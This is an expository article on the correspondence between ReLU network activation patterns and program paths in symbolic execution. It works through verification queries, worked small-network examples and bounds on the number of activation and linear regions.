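# ReLU activation patterns as program paths: symbolic execution applied to neural networks

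## Background: ReLU networks and symbolic execution

A ReLU network is a neural network whose only nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero. Each ReLU behaves like an if-statement that is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. The list of which ReLUs are on and off for one input, called the activation pattern, resembles the route that one run takes through a program's branches. Symbolic execution, which software engineers have used since the 1970s to analyse such routes, runs a program on symbols instead of numbers, works out the constraints an input must satisfy to follow each route, and passes them to a solver. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) applied this method by translating a ReLU network into an ordinary program. Researchers use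 the analogy both to find inputs on which a network fails and to prove that no such input exists.

### Feedforward ReLU networks

A feedforward network sends a vector of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers, with no cycles. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer *i* takes the vector **z**ᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes

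**z**ᵢ = σ(**W**ᵢ**z**ᵢ₋₁ + **b**ᵢ),

where **W**ᵢ is a matrix of weights, **b**ᵢ is a vector of constants called biases, and σ is the activation function. The expression inside the brackets is an affine map: it multiplies the inputs by constants, sums them and adds a further constant. A layer that does only this is an affine layer. In a ReLU network σ(z) = max(0, z), applied to each number separately. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and produces one score per possible answer, and a classifier then picks the answer with the highest score. Training sets the weights and biases. After training they are constants, and only the input varies.

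The ReLUs matter because composing affine maps only produces another affine map. With ReLUs in between, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*).

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights 2 and −3, and bias 1. For the input (4, 1), the affine part gives 2·4 − 3·1 + 1 = 6, and the ReLU outputs 6. For the input (1, 2), the affine part gives 2·1 − 3·2 + 1 = −3, and the ReLU outputs 0. The line 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 = 0 separates the inputs where the neuron outputs the value of the affine expression from those where it outputs 0.

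For a given input, a ReLU is either active (on) or inactive (off), and this state is called its phase. Conventions differ when the value entering the ReLU is exactly zero, though the output is 0 either way. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) counts this case as active, while Albarghouthi's logical encoding of the ReLU counts it as inactive.

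### Symbolic execution

King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, presented symbolic execution as a middle course between testing a program and proving it correct. An ordinary test checks one input, and a proof covers every input but needs a precise specification and a great deal of labour. A symbolic run covers a whole class of inputs at once. The following program shows how, with x and y as whole numbers:

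```
r = 0
if x > y:
    r = x - y
if r > 5:
    error()
return r
```

The first three lines set r to max(0, x − y), so this program happens to contain a ReLU.

A symbolic execution engine starts by giving x and y the symbols α and β, which can stand for any whole numbers. As it runs, it maintains a symbolic store, which maps each variable to an expression over α and β, and a path condition, which is the conjunction of the branch conditions that an input must satisfy to follow the current path. The path condition starts as "true".

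At the first if-statement both outcomes are possible, so the engine forks into two copies. The first copy adds α > β to its path condition and stores α − β as the value of r. The second adds α ≤ β and leaves r at 0. When the first copy reaches the test r > 5, it substitutes the stored expression and gets α − β > 5, which can also be true or false, so it forks again. In the second copy the test becomes 0 > 5, which is false for every input, so that copy continues without forking.

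Two if-statements allow four combinations of outcomes, and a solver sorts them as follows.

| x > y | r > 5 | Path condition | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | α > β and α − β > 5 | x = 6, y = 0 (reaches the error) |
| true | false | α > β and α − β ≤ 5 | x = 1, y = 0 |
| false | true | α ≤ β and 0 > 5 | no solution |
| false | false | α ≤ β and 0 ≤ 5 | x = 0, y = 0 |

A path is feasible if at least one input follows it. The solver returns such an input if it exists, and a programmer can run it as a test. Otherwise, the solver reports that no solution exists, and the engine drops the path. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2018) write in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* that most engines make this check at every branch, since any continuation of an infeasible path is also infeasible.

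King noted that every completed path in the tree created by the forks has at least one ordinary input that follows it. He also noted that the path conditions of any two completed paths exclude each other, because where the paths split, one took on a condition and the other took on its negation. The completed paths therefore divide the inputs into classes that do not overlap. King also pointed out that substituting numbers for the symbols and then running the program gives the same result as running it symbolically and substituting afterwards.

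All this assumes a perfect solver and exact arithmetic. King warned that an engine with a weaker solver may keep following a path that no real run could take. Algebraic simplification can also change a result when the computer rounds numbers.

Work on King's own system, EFFIGY, began in 1973. King ran it on a binary search through an array of five elements, with symbols for the elements and for the value sought. The tree had only eleven completed paths, five on which the search succeeded and six on which it failed, but together they covered every possible choice of array contents and target. King credits L. Peter Deutsch with arriving at the idea independently, and *SELECT*, a debugging system based on symbolic execution, dates from 1975. Lecture slides from the University of Washington also list a 1976 system by Lori Clarke that generated test data in the same way.

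### Concolic testing

Classical symbolic execution stalls when a path condition is too hard for the solver or the program calls outside code that the engine cannot inspect. Concolic testing avoids much of this problem by running the program on concrete values and recording the path condition alongside. Sen, Marinov and Agha (2005) coined the word "concolic" in *CUTE* by combining "concrete" and "symbolic".

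A concolic tester might begin on the program above with the random input x = 3, y = 7. Both tests are false. The tester records α ≤ β for the first test and nothing for the second, since 0 > 5 contains no symbol. It then negates the recorded condition and uses the solver to find an input with α > β. Suppose the solver returns x = 1, y = 0. The new run takes the first branch, sets r to 1, and fails the test r > 5, so its path condition is α > β and α − β ≤ 5. The tester keeps α > β, negates the other conjunct, and gets x = 6, y = 0, which triggers the error. No untried branch remains, so the three runs have covered all three feasible paths.

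The method goes back to *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005), which addressed a weakness of random testing. If x is a random 32-bit number, a branch that requires x to equal 10 has one chance in 2³² of running. The paper demonstrated the method on a function that crashes when x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10. The first random input, x = 269167349 and y = 889801541, satisfied the first condition but not the second. DART negated the resulting constraint, 2x ≠ x + 10, the solver returned x = 10, and the next run crashed. DART also found ways to crash 65% of about 600 functions in oSIP, an open-source internet telephony library. CUTE extended the technique to inputs that contain pointers, such as linked lists. Sen and colleagues credit Larson and Austin with combining concrete and symbolic execution earlier, but only to look for errors along the path of a user-supplied input.

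Values from the concrete run can also replace symbolic ones when a constraint is too hard to solve. *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing* (Cadar and Sen, 2013) gives the example of a branch that requires x to equal the remainder of y² divided by 50, which a solver for linear constraints cannot handle. If y = 7 in the current run, the tester substitutes 7 for y, which reduces the requirement to x = 49, and can then reach the branch. Fixing y at 7 makes the search incomplete, however, because the tester can miss feasible paths that need another value. The new input may also follow a different path from the intended one when the engine models an operation inexactly. Baldoni and colleagues cite a rate of over 60% for such divergences in work on SAGE, a Microsoft tool.

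### What the solvers decide

A linear programming (LP) solver decides whether a set of linear inequalities over real-valued variables has a common solution, and can find a solution that maximizes or minimizes a chosen linear expression. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver does the same when some variables must be whole numbers, often 0 or 1, which lets the constraints express an either/or choice. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a formula can be true when it uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine statements from a mathematical theory such as linear arithmetic.

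Every path condition in the table above is a conjunction of linear inequalities. If x and y were real numbers, an LP solver could solve each one quickly. A formula that covers several paths at once contains "or", so it needs a MILP or SMT solver. For linear arithmetic over the reals, these two kinds of solver handle equivalent problems. Albarghouthi notes that the problems are NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, but efficient solvers can still handle large formulas in practice. For polynomial inequalities, the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case. If formulas can include functions such as the exponential or the cosine, no algorithm can decide all of them.

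Networks and programs compute with rounded machine numbers, but most research on verifying networks with solvers treats these numbers as exact reals, because constraints over machine arithmetic are harder to solve in practice.

### Path explosion

Two if-statements gave four combinations of outcomes. A program with n branches in sequence has 2ⁿ feasible paths if the branches are independent, meaning that the outcomes at some branches never rule out an outcome at another. Ten such branches give 1,024 paths, and thirty give more than a billion. This growth is called path explosion, and it is the main reason symbolic execution rarely runs to completion on large programs.

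Branches in real programs are rarely independent. A teaching example from the University of Milano-Bicocca has two consecutive if-statements that both test whether x > 0, so only two of the four combinations are feasible. Cadar and Sen describe experiments on medium-sized applications in which often fewer than 20% of the branches that depended on symbolic input were feasible in both directions. This lowers the exponent in the number of feasible paths, but the growth is usually still exponential.

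Loops can make the number of paths infinite rather than exponential. Each pass through a loop ends with a test of whether to repeat it, and if that test depends on the input, every possible number of passes is a separate path. King's example was a procedure that raises x to the power y by repeated multiplication. It has one path for y < 1, another for y = 1, another for y = 2, and so on without end. In practice, engineers cap the number of passes or the running time and accept that they may miss a path beyond the cap. They can also explore the most promising paths first or merge several paths into one symbolic state.

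### Verification queries

For the example program, the question was whether any input reaches the error line. The corresponding question for a network is the verification query. Elsaleh and colleagues define it by an input region X and a region Y of unwanted outputs, both usually described by linear constraints. The query is whether some x in X has f(x) in Y, where f is the function the network computes. SAT (satisfiable) means such an input exists, and it serves as a counterexample. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means none exists, so the network is safe in this respect for every input in X.

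*Learning to Split* (2025) gives a small example. The network has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and any output of −0.5 or less is unwanted. The input (0.3, 0.7) produces −0.6, so the answer is SAT.

Queries about larger networks have the same form. For an image classifier, X might be the set of images whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount ε, and Y the set of outputs in which some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. UNSAT then means that no such change can alter the classification. Another well-studied example is a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which scores each possible manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest score. Albarghouthi gives one of its requirements as follows: if the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and one's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing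 must be below 1,500. In the matching query, X is the set of inputs that meet those conditions, and Y is the set of outputs in which that score is 1,500 or more.

Some researchers, including Liu and colleagues, state the problem the other way round. They define Y as the set of acceptable outputs and try to show that every x in X produces an output in Y. They call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A complete verifier also never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. The verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so exact answers take a lot of computation in the worst case.

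## How an activation pattern corresponds to a program path

Engineers normally run a ReLU network as a series of matrix multiplications with no branches in it. The branches come from a translation. DeepCheck, the tool that Gopinath and colleagues built, turns each neuron into a short piece of code. With the notation simplified, the code for neuron i of a layer is:

```
val = 0
for each neuron j in the previous layer:
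    val = val + w[j][i] * s[j]
val = val + b[i]
if val > 0:
    s_new[i] = val
else:
    s_new[i] = 0
```

The array s holds the outputs of the previous layer. The loop runs once per neuron in that layer, whatever the input, so a symbolic execution engine goes through it without forking and can fork only at the last test. Running this code for every neuron, layer by layer, computes the same function as the network. An input's path through the program is determined by whether the test for each ReLU is true or false, and the list of those outcomes is the activation pattern.

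Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, also remove the loop by writing all the weighted sums of a layer as one assignment to a vector. Their example network, which has two inputs and seven ReLUs, becomes a program with two vector assignments, seven if-statements and a return line. Larger networks need only these same kinds of statement. The assignments apply affine maps, and the tests compare an affine expression with zero.

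Both translations stop at the network's final scores. A classifier then compares those scores to pick a label. Because this comparison comes after the last ReLU, two inputs with the same activation pattern can receive different labels.

### From a pattern to a path condition

For a network with ReLUs numbered 1 to N, an activation pattern is a vector a of N zeros and ones, where aᵢ is 1 if ReLU i is active and 0 if it is inactive. For each layer, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, form a diagonal matrix **D** whose diagonal entries are that layer's part of a. Multiplying a vector by **D** keeps the entries of the active neurons and replaces the others with zero, just as the ReLUs do for an input with this pattern.

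Write **g** for the values entering the ReLUs of a layer, known as pre-activations. For a network with two hidden layers, fixing the pattern a gives

**g**₁ = **W**₁**x** + **b**₁

**g**₂ = **W**₂**D**₁**g**₁ + **b**₂

fₐ(**x**) = **W**₃**D**₂**g**₂ + **b**₃.

Every step is affine, so fₐ is affine too. It multiplies the input by a single matrix, **W**₃**D**₂**W**₂**D**₁**W**₁, and adds a constant vector.

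One can evaluate fₐ for any vector a and any input, but it is sure to match the network's output only where the input really has pattern a. That is the case when, for every ReLU i,

gᵢ(**x**) > 0 if aᵢ = 1, and gᵢ(**x**) ≤ 0 if aᵢ = 0.

These inequalities suffice by induction on the layers. The first layer's pre-activations do not depend on the pattern, so its inequalities hold exactly when its ReLUs have the phases listed in a. In that case **D**₁**g**₁ is the layer's true output, so **g**₂ gives the true pre-activations of the second layer. The same argument then applies to each later layer in turn.

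The conjunction of these N inequalities is the path condition, and the inputs that satisfy it form the activation region of a. Each inequality is linear in **x**, so the inputs that satisfy it form a half-space, which is the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. The activation region is the intersection of these N half-spaces, so it is a polyhedron. It is convex because if two points satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point on the line segment between them. Some faces of the polyhedron may be missing, because a strict inequality excludes its boundary.

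Path conditions in a ReLU network are always linear, so an LP solver can decide whether a given activation pattern is feasible. In ordinary programs, path conditions can contain products, remainders or calls to unknown code.

In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023), Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues proved that the correspondence is exact. Their symbolic execution engine tracks the part of the network still to run, the affine function computed so far, and the path condition. At an affine layer, it composes the layer's map with the stored function. At ReLU i, it forks. The active copy adds the inequality for "on" to its path condition and leaves the function unchanged. The inactive copy adds the negation and multiplies the function by an identity matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is 0 instead of 1. Multiplying these matrices together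 for all the inactive neurons of a layer gives **D**. They proved by induction over the steps that the paths together compute the network's function on every input. After any number of steps, the path conditions divide the input space into polyhedra that do not overlap. King's observations about programs therefore carry over to ReLU networks, as long as the arithmetic is exact.

A path condition has one inequality per ReLU, but most of them may be redundant. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved that for almost all choices of weights the average region has at most 2d faces, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width or depth. In a network with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, on average at most ten of a path condition's 300 inequalities form the region's boundary, and the rest follow from those.

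### A network with six neurons

Stargalla and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a network that has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three ReLUs each. All its biases are zero. Numbered from 1 to 6, the neurons compute:

- n₁ = max(0, x), n₂ = max(0, y), n₃ = max(0, −y)
- n₄ = max(0, −n₁ + n₂ − n₃), n₅ = max(0, n₂), n₆ = max(0, n₃)

The output is n₄ − n₅ + n₆. Since n₂ − n₃ always equals y, this simplifies to f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)).

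In the pattern 110110, the first two neurons of each layer are active and the third is not, so both **D** matrices have 1, 1, 0 on the diagonal. The first layer's pre-activations are x, y and −y, so its phases require x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0. The layer then outputs (x, y, 0). The second layer's pre-activations are −x + y, y and 0, so its phases require −x + y > 0, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. The six conditions reduce to y > x > 0. The network's output is (−x + y) − y + 0 = −x.

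The point (1, 2) satisfies the condition. For this input, the first and second layers both output (1, 2, 0), and the network returns 1 − 2 + 0 = −1, which is −x.

Six ReLUs allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns, but only seven are feasible:

| Pattern | Inputs that produce it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 110110 | y > x > 0 | −x |
| 110010 | x ≥ y > 0 | −y |
| 100000 | x > 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 101001 | x > 0, y < 0 | −y |
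| 001001 | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 000000 | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 010110 | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 |

The other 57 patterns are infeasible because, as in programs, the outcome of one test can determine the outcome of another. Neurons 2 and 3 cannot both be active, since y cannot be positive and negative at once. Neuron 5 always has the same phase as neuron 2, and neuron 6 the same phase as neuron 3. These facts leave 12 candidates. The constraints on neuron 4 rule out five of them, because it can be either on or off only when x and y are both positive. If y ≤ 0 it must be off, and if y > 0 and x ≤ 0 it must be on.

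Schlüter and colleagues call a test vacuous when the earlier tests on a path already imply its outcome, and their method deletes such tests. The test at neuron 5 is vacuous on every path. An inequality can also become redundant because of a later test. On the path for 110110, both outcomes of the test y > 0 at neuron 2 are possible when the engine reaches it, but once neuron 4 adds y > x, the other inequalities imply y > 0.

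A pattern that leaves out earlier neurons may not give a convex set of inputs. For example, if the pattern requires only that neuron 4 is off, the inputs must satisfy y ≤ max(0, x). The points (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both do, but their midpoint (0, 1) does not. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that a partial pattern gives a convex set if, for each neuron in it, it also includes every neuron that feeds into that one. The path condition of a half-finished run has this property because the program has already been through all the earlier layers. A pattern on a single later layer, such as those in *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that extracts rules from neuron activations, corresponds in general to a union of convex sets.

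*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses "path" in a second sense, for a chain of connections that passes through one neuron per layer. A single input can activate many such chains, whereas a program path covers the phases of all the neurons. The contributions of the active chains add up to the affine function of the whole pattern. At the point (1, 2), three active chains have nonzero weight. The chain from x through neurons 1 and 4 contributes −x, the chain from y through 2 and 4 contributes y, and the chain from y through 2 and 5 contributes −y, for a sum of −x.

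### Ties at zero

The condition 0 ≤ 0 in the example comes from neuron 6, whose pre-activation is exactly zero throughout the region y > x > 0. DeepCheck's code treats a zero as inactive, while Schlüter and colleagues treat it as active, which changes the activation pattern from 110110 to 110111.

The choice also changes the number of patterns. If zero counts as active, neurons 5 and 6 are active for every input, and the example has eight feasible patterns instead of seven. The extra pattern occurs at the origin, where all six pre-activations are zero. If zero counts as inactive, the origin has the same pattern as the negative x-axis, 000000.

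Some researchers let both phases hold at zero. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) counts a neuron with pre-activation zero as both active and inactive. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses the same overlap, defining the ReLU by two cases that both include zero. All inequalities are then non-strict, which suits LP solvers, and the regions include their boundaries. But an input on a boundary now has several patterns, so it no longer corresponds to a unique path. In the six-neuron network, the origin satisfies all 64 path conditions, so every pattern becomes feasible.

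Gaines and Bi record 1 for a positive pre-activation, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a pre-activation of exactly zero, so they don't have to count zero as either active or inactive. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) uses strict inequalities for both the active and inactive cases, so an input that gives any neuron a pre-activation of zero belongs to no region.

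The choice of convention never changes the network's output and usually has little effect on the regions. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness of ReLU*, proved that for almost every choice of weights and biases, ties occur only on boundaries of lower dimension than the input space. For instance, if all the neurons feeding into a ReLU are off, its pre-activation equals its bias, so a tie over the whole region requires a bias of exactly zero. The six-neuron network is an exception because all its biases are zero. Giving neuron 6 any nonzero bias would break the tie in the region y > x > 0. In practice, one has to watch for such ties in networks built without biases.

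### Different patterns with the same function

In the table, the patterns 001001 and 101001 both give the output −y. Their regions lie side by side below the x-axis, and neuron 1 switches on where x becomes positive. Neuron 1 feeds only neuron 4, which is off in both regions, so the switch doesn't change the output. Two paths through a program can likewise return the same expression.

Such differences do not affect linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick remove from the input space all points where the gradient of the network's function jumps, and the connected pieces that remain are the linear regions. The example has three, one each for the outputs 0, −x and −y. The region for −y includes the areas of 001001, 101001 and 110010 (apart from the boundary where x = y), along with the ray where y = 0 and x > 0.

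Unlike an activation region, a linear region need not be convex. The points (−4, −1) and (4, 3) both lie in the region for −y, but at their midpoint (0, 1) the network returns 0 instead of −1. A single conjunction of linear inequalities therefore cannot describe the region, so a solver that needs one has to split the region into convex parts.

Activation regions depend on how the network is built, whereas linear regions depend only on the function it computes. Adding a ReLU whose output is unused can split activation regions, but it leaves the linear regions unchanged. Program paths similarly depend on how the code is written, so two programs that compute the same function can have very different paths. Stargalla and colleagues found six competing definitions of a linear region in the literature, two based on activation patterns and four on the function alone.

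Hanin and Rolnick note that many activation regions can merge into one linear region, for example when a whole layer is switched off. Suppose we add a third layer to the example, with a single ReLU that computes max(0, f(x, y) − 2), and restrict x and y to values between −1 and 1. In that range f is never greater than 1, so the new ReLU is always off and the network always returns 0. The seven patterns remain, each with a 0 added at the end, and a symbolic execution engine would still follow seven paths, even though all seven lie in a single linear region. Any later layers would add no forks, because their inputs would be constants.

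Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for almost all weights and biases, most activation regions lie in different linear regions.

### What depends on the encoding

Except for ties, the network determines which inputs share an activation pattern and which affine function applies to them. The programmer who translates the network into code still has several choices.

Program statements run one after another, but the neurons of a layer have no order, and hardware usually computes many of them at the same time. Schlüter and Nolte put them in sequence by splitting the layer's ReLU into partial ReLUs, each of which acts on one neuron and leaves the others unchanged. Any sequence gives the same completed paths, because setting one neuron's output to zero does not change the pre-activation of another neuron in the same layer. A single case distinction for the whole layer gives the same number of paths,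 but it needs 2ⁿ branches for n neurons, while the sequence needs n if-statements.

The order of the tests does affect the number of intermediate states. In the first layer of the example, an engine that tests neurons 1, 2 and 3 in that order has two feasible states after the first test, four after the second and six after the third. If it tests them in the order 2, 3, 1, it has two, three and six. Neurons 2 and 3 both depend on y, so testing them first lets the engine rule out their infeasible combination earlier.

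The order of the layers is part of the computation. When y > 0, the pre-activation of neuron 4 is y − x if neuron 1 is on and y if neuron 1 is off. An engine cannot write the test for whether neuron 4 is on as a single linear inequality in x and y until it has fixed neuron 1 as on or off.

The path condition can also be written with different sets of variables. An engine can substitute expressions as it goes, so that every inequality refers only to the inputs. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* instead keeps a variable for every pre-activation and every ReLU output. The constraints for one pattern then describe a polyhedron in a much higher-dimensional space, and the activation region is the polyhedron's projection onto the input coordinates. This avoids multiplying the weight matrices together but gives the solver more variables to handle.

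A program can compute a ReLU without branching. In NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 7.0*, a low-level instruction set for graphics processors, the instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third has a ReLU mode. Artem-B (2024), in *Add patterns for fma.relu*, reviewed a change that makes the LLVM compiler use this single instruction in place of a multiply-add followed by a maximum with zero. The processor executes the instruction the same way whether or not the result is positive, so the machine code has no branch on which a symbolic execution engine could fork.

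The same rewriting works for ordinary programs. The example program in the background section has three feasible paths. If its first three lines became r = max(0, x − y), with max as a built-in operation, only the test r > 5 would remain, leaving two paths. The path conditions would then contain the expression max(0, α − β), and the solver would have to handle its two cases itself.

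## How many activation patterns a network has

A network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns, one for each way of setting every neuron on or off. For 100 neurons, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The six-neuron network above has only 7 feasible patterns out of 64. The gap between the feasible number and the maximum depends heavily on the number of inputs. Depth can enormously increase the number of feasible patterns in networks designed to have many, but it has much less effect in random and trained networks.

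### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between active and inactive at a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. The number of patterns is the number of pieces into which these hyperplanes cut the input space.

With two inputs, if no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, the k-th line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines once. These crossings cut the line into k pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two, so the k-th line adds k regions. Starting from a single region, 100 lines give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions.

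For m neurons and n inputs, the maximum is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this formula from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky. With m = 100 and n = 2 it gives 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 again. A layer reaches the maximum when its hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that a slight shift of any of them leaves the number of regions unchanged. Almost every choice of weights and biases satisfies this. Gaines and Bi trained networks with one layer of 16 neurons on different data with four inputs, and each had exactly 2,517 regions, as the formula predicts.

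The number of inputs makes a large difference. For 100 neurons in one layer the formula gives:

| Inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 5 | about 7.9 × 10⁷ |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 50 | about 6.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Once n is at least m, the sum contains every nonzero C(m, i) and equals 2ᵐ. The neurons' weight vectors can then be linearly independent, in which case every list of m pre-activations is produced by some input and every combination of phases is feasible. Images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so a first layer of 100 neurons can show all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, although some may require pixel values outside the permitted range. With only 50 inputs, the layer can still show more than half of the patterns.

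### How depth multiplies regions

The boundary where a second-layer neuron changes phase can bend wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary. Gaines and Bi draw an example with two inputs and three first-layer neurons, whose lines make seven regions. The boundary of one second-layer neuron forms a closed ring that splits six of them in two, which brings the total to 13. A fourth straight line could cross at most four of the seven, for a total of 11.

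Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, showed that this effect can give deep networks many more linear regions than a single layer with the same number of units. Montúfar and colleagues then strengthened the result and explained it as folding. A small version of their construction has one input x between 0 and 1, and two neurons per layer:

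a = max(0, 2x), b = max(0, 4x − 2), t = a − b.

As x goes from 0 to ½, t rises from 0 to 1. As x continues to 1, t falls back to 0. The layer folds the interval in half, so x and 1 − x produce the same t. The next layer does the same to t, and its weights can absorb the subtraction a − b because the subtraction is affine. That layer's second neuron is on when t > ½, which happens when x is between ¼ and ¾. Together the two layers divide the interval into four pieces with four different patterns.

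Each additional layer doubles the number of pieces, because its neurons switch inside every folded copy of the interval. Ten such layers, with 20 neurons in total, produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21.

With n inputs, the construction gives each input an equal share of a layer's neurons and folds each coordinate separately. For L layers of w neurons each, where w is at least n, Montúfar and colleagues proved that the best choice of weights yields at least

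⌊w/n⌋ⁿ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ × [C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, n)]

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each extra layer multiplies this bound by about (w/n)ⁿ, whereas in the 2013 result the factor was only about w/n. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, improved ⌊w/n⌋ to ⌊w/n⌋ + 1 for layers with at least 3n neurons, and also proved a tighter upper bound. For two inputs and three layers of ten neurons, the results compare as follows:

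| Quantity | Regions |
|---|---|
| One layer of 30 neurons, maximum | 466 |
| Three layers of 10, lower bound on the maximum (Montúfar and colleagues) | 35,000 |
| Three layers of 10, lower bound on the maximum (Serra and colleagues) | 72,576 |
| Three layers of 10, upper bound (Serra and colleagues) | 175,616 |
| All combinations of 30 phases | 1,073,741,824 |

For a network with a single input and at least three neurons in every layer, Serra and colleagues found that the exact maximum is the product of the layer widths after adding 1 to each.

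Their upper bound uses the fact that inactive neurons can reduce the dimension of a layer's output. If only k neurons of a layer are active in a region, the layer's output can vary in at most k directions there, so the next layer's hyperplanes divide the region as if the network had only k inputs. If all neurons of the layer are inactive, its output is constant and the next layer cannot divide the region.

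With 20 inputs, a network with two layers of ten neurons has at most 616,666 activation patterns. The first layer has C(10, k) patterns with k active neurons, and the second layer can split the region for each pattern into at most C(10, 0) + … + C(10, k) parts. The total is the product of these two counts, summed over k from 0 to 10. A single layer of 20 neurons can reach 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns. Serra and colleagues proved that when there are at least as many inputs as neurons in total, putting all the neurons in one layer always gives a higher maximum than dividing them among equally wide layers. Deep networks have the advantage when there are few inputs relative to neurons.

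A narrow layer reduces the number of regions most when it is near the input, because later layers cannot recover the lost dimensions. Serra and colleagues saw this in practice. They trained small MNIST classifiers with 22 neurons split in different ways between two hidden layers, and counted every region for pixel values from 0 to 1. As the bound suggests, the networks had fewer regions when the first layer was the narrow one.

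### Average counts

The folding network has carefully chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small changes to these weights preserve the regions, so a network with random weights has some chance, possibly tiny, of reaching the same count. Hanin and Rolnick studied the average count instead.

Their theorem concerns a random network with N neurons and n inputs, and a cube in the input space whose sides exceed some minimum length. The expected number of activation regions that meet the cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

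(T·N)ⁿ / n! if N ≥ n, and 2ᴺ if N ≤ n,

for some constant T. The network must meet these conditions:

- It is a feedforward network with one output, and no two connections share a weight.
- The weights have a joint probability density, and so do the biases once the weights are known. This excludes biases fixed at zero.
- The gradients of the pre-activations are bounded on average. For a constant C and every neuron z, the expected value of ‖∇z(x)‖ᵐ is at most Cᵐ for every input x and every m ≥ 1.
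- The biases are not too concentrated, in the sense that the joint density of any k of them, given everything else, is at most Bᵏ for some constant B.

Depth enters the bound only through T, which depends on C and B. At a standard random initialization, C stays moderate as long as the layers are wide relative to the network's depth. Hanin and Rolnick proved separately that setting all biases to zero never increases the total number of regions.

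In a network with one input x, a neuron's pre-activation is its bias plus a function z(x), so the neuron changes phase wherever z(x) crosses minus the bias. To cross a typical level many times in a unit of length, z(x) must rise and fall repeatedly over a wide range, which requires steep slopes. If the absolute slope averages at most C and the density of the bias is at most B, the expected number of crossings per unit of length is at most C·B. Each neuron therefore adds a bounded number of boundaries per unit of length on average, whatever layer it is in.

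The folding network exceeds this limit because its slopes are steep. After ten layers, t rises or falls 1,024 times as fast as x, and the bias in every layer is exactly at the middle of t's range. A random network with moderate gradients is very unlikely to have both features, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that they are also hard to learn through gradient-based training.

For a network with n inputs, the proof counts corners, the points where n boundaries meet. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n of the N neurons, which is roughly Nⁿ/n! when N is much larger than n, and each corner touches at most 2ⁿ regions, so the bound has the same form as the count for a single layer. Hanin and Rolnick expect the average number of regions over the whole input space to be about Nⁿ/n! at initialization, for deep and shallow networks alike, but they support this only with a heuristic argument and experiments.

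For image-sized inputs, the theorem does not improve on the trivial bound. With 784 inputs, 1,000 neurons and T = 1, its bound (T·N)ⁿ/n! is about 10⁴²¹, far above the trivial bound of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

### What a slice can show

The theorem allows weights and biases to depend on one another, so it would cover trained networks if C and B stayed moderate during training. Nobody has proved that they do, but Hanin and Rolnick tested this experimentally. They trained networks on MNIST and, because they could not count all regions in the 784-dimensional input space, counted those on planes through the origin and two training images. Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the count began near N²/2, dipped slightly, and recovered, without ever growing exponentially.

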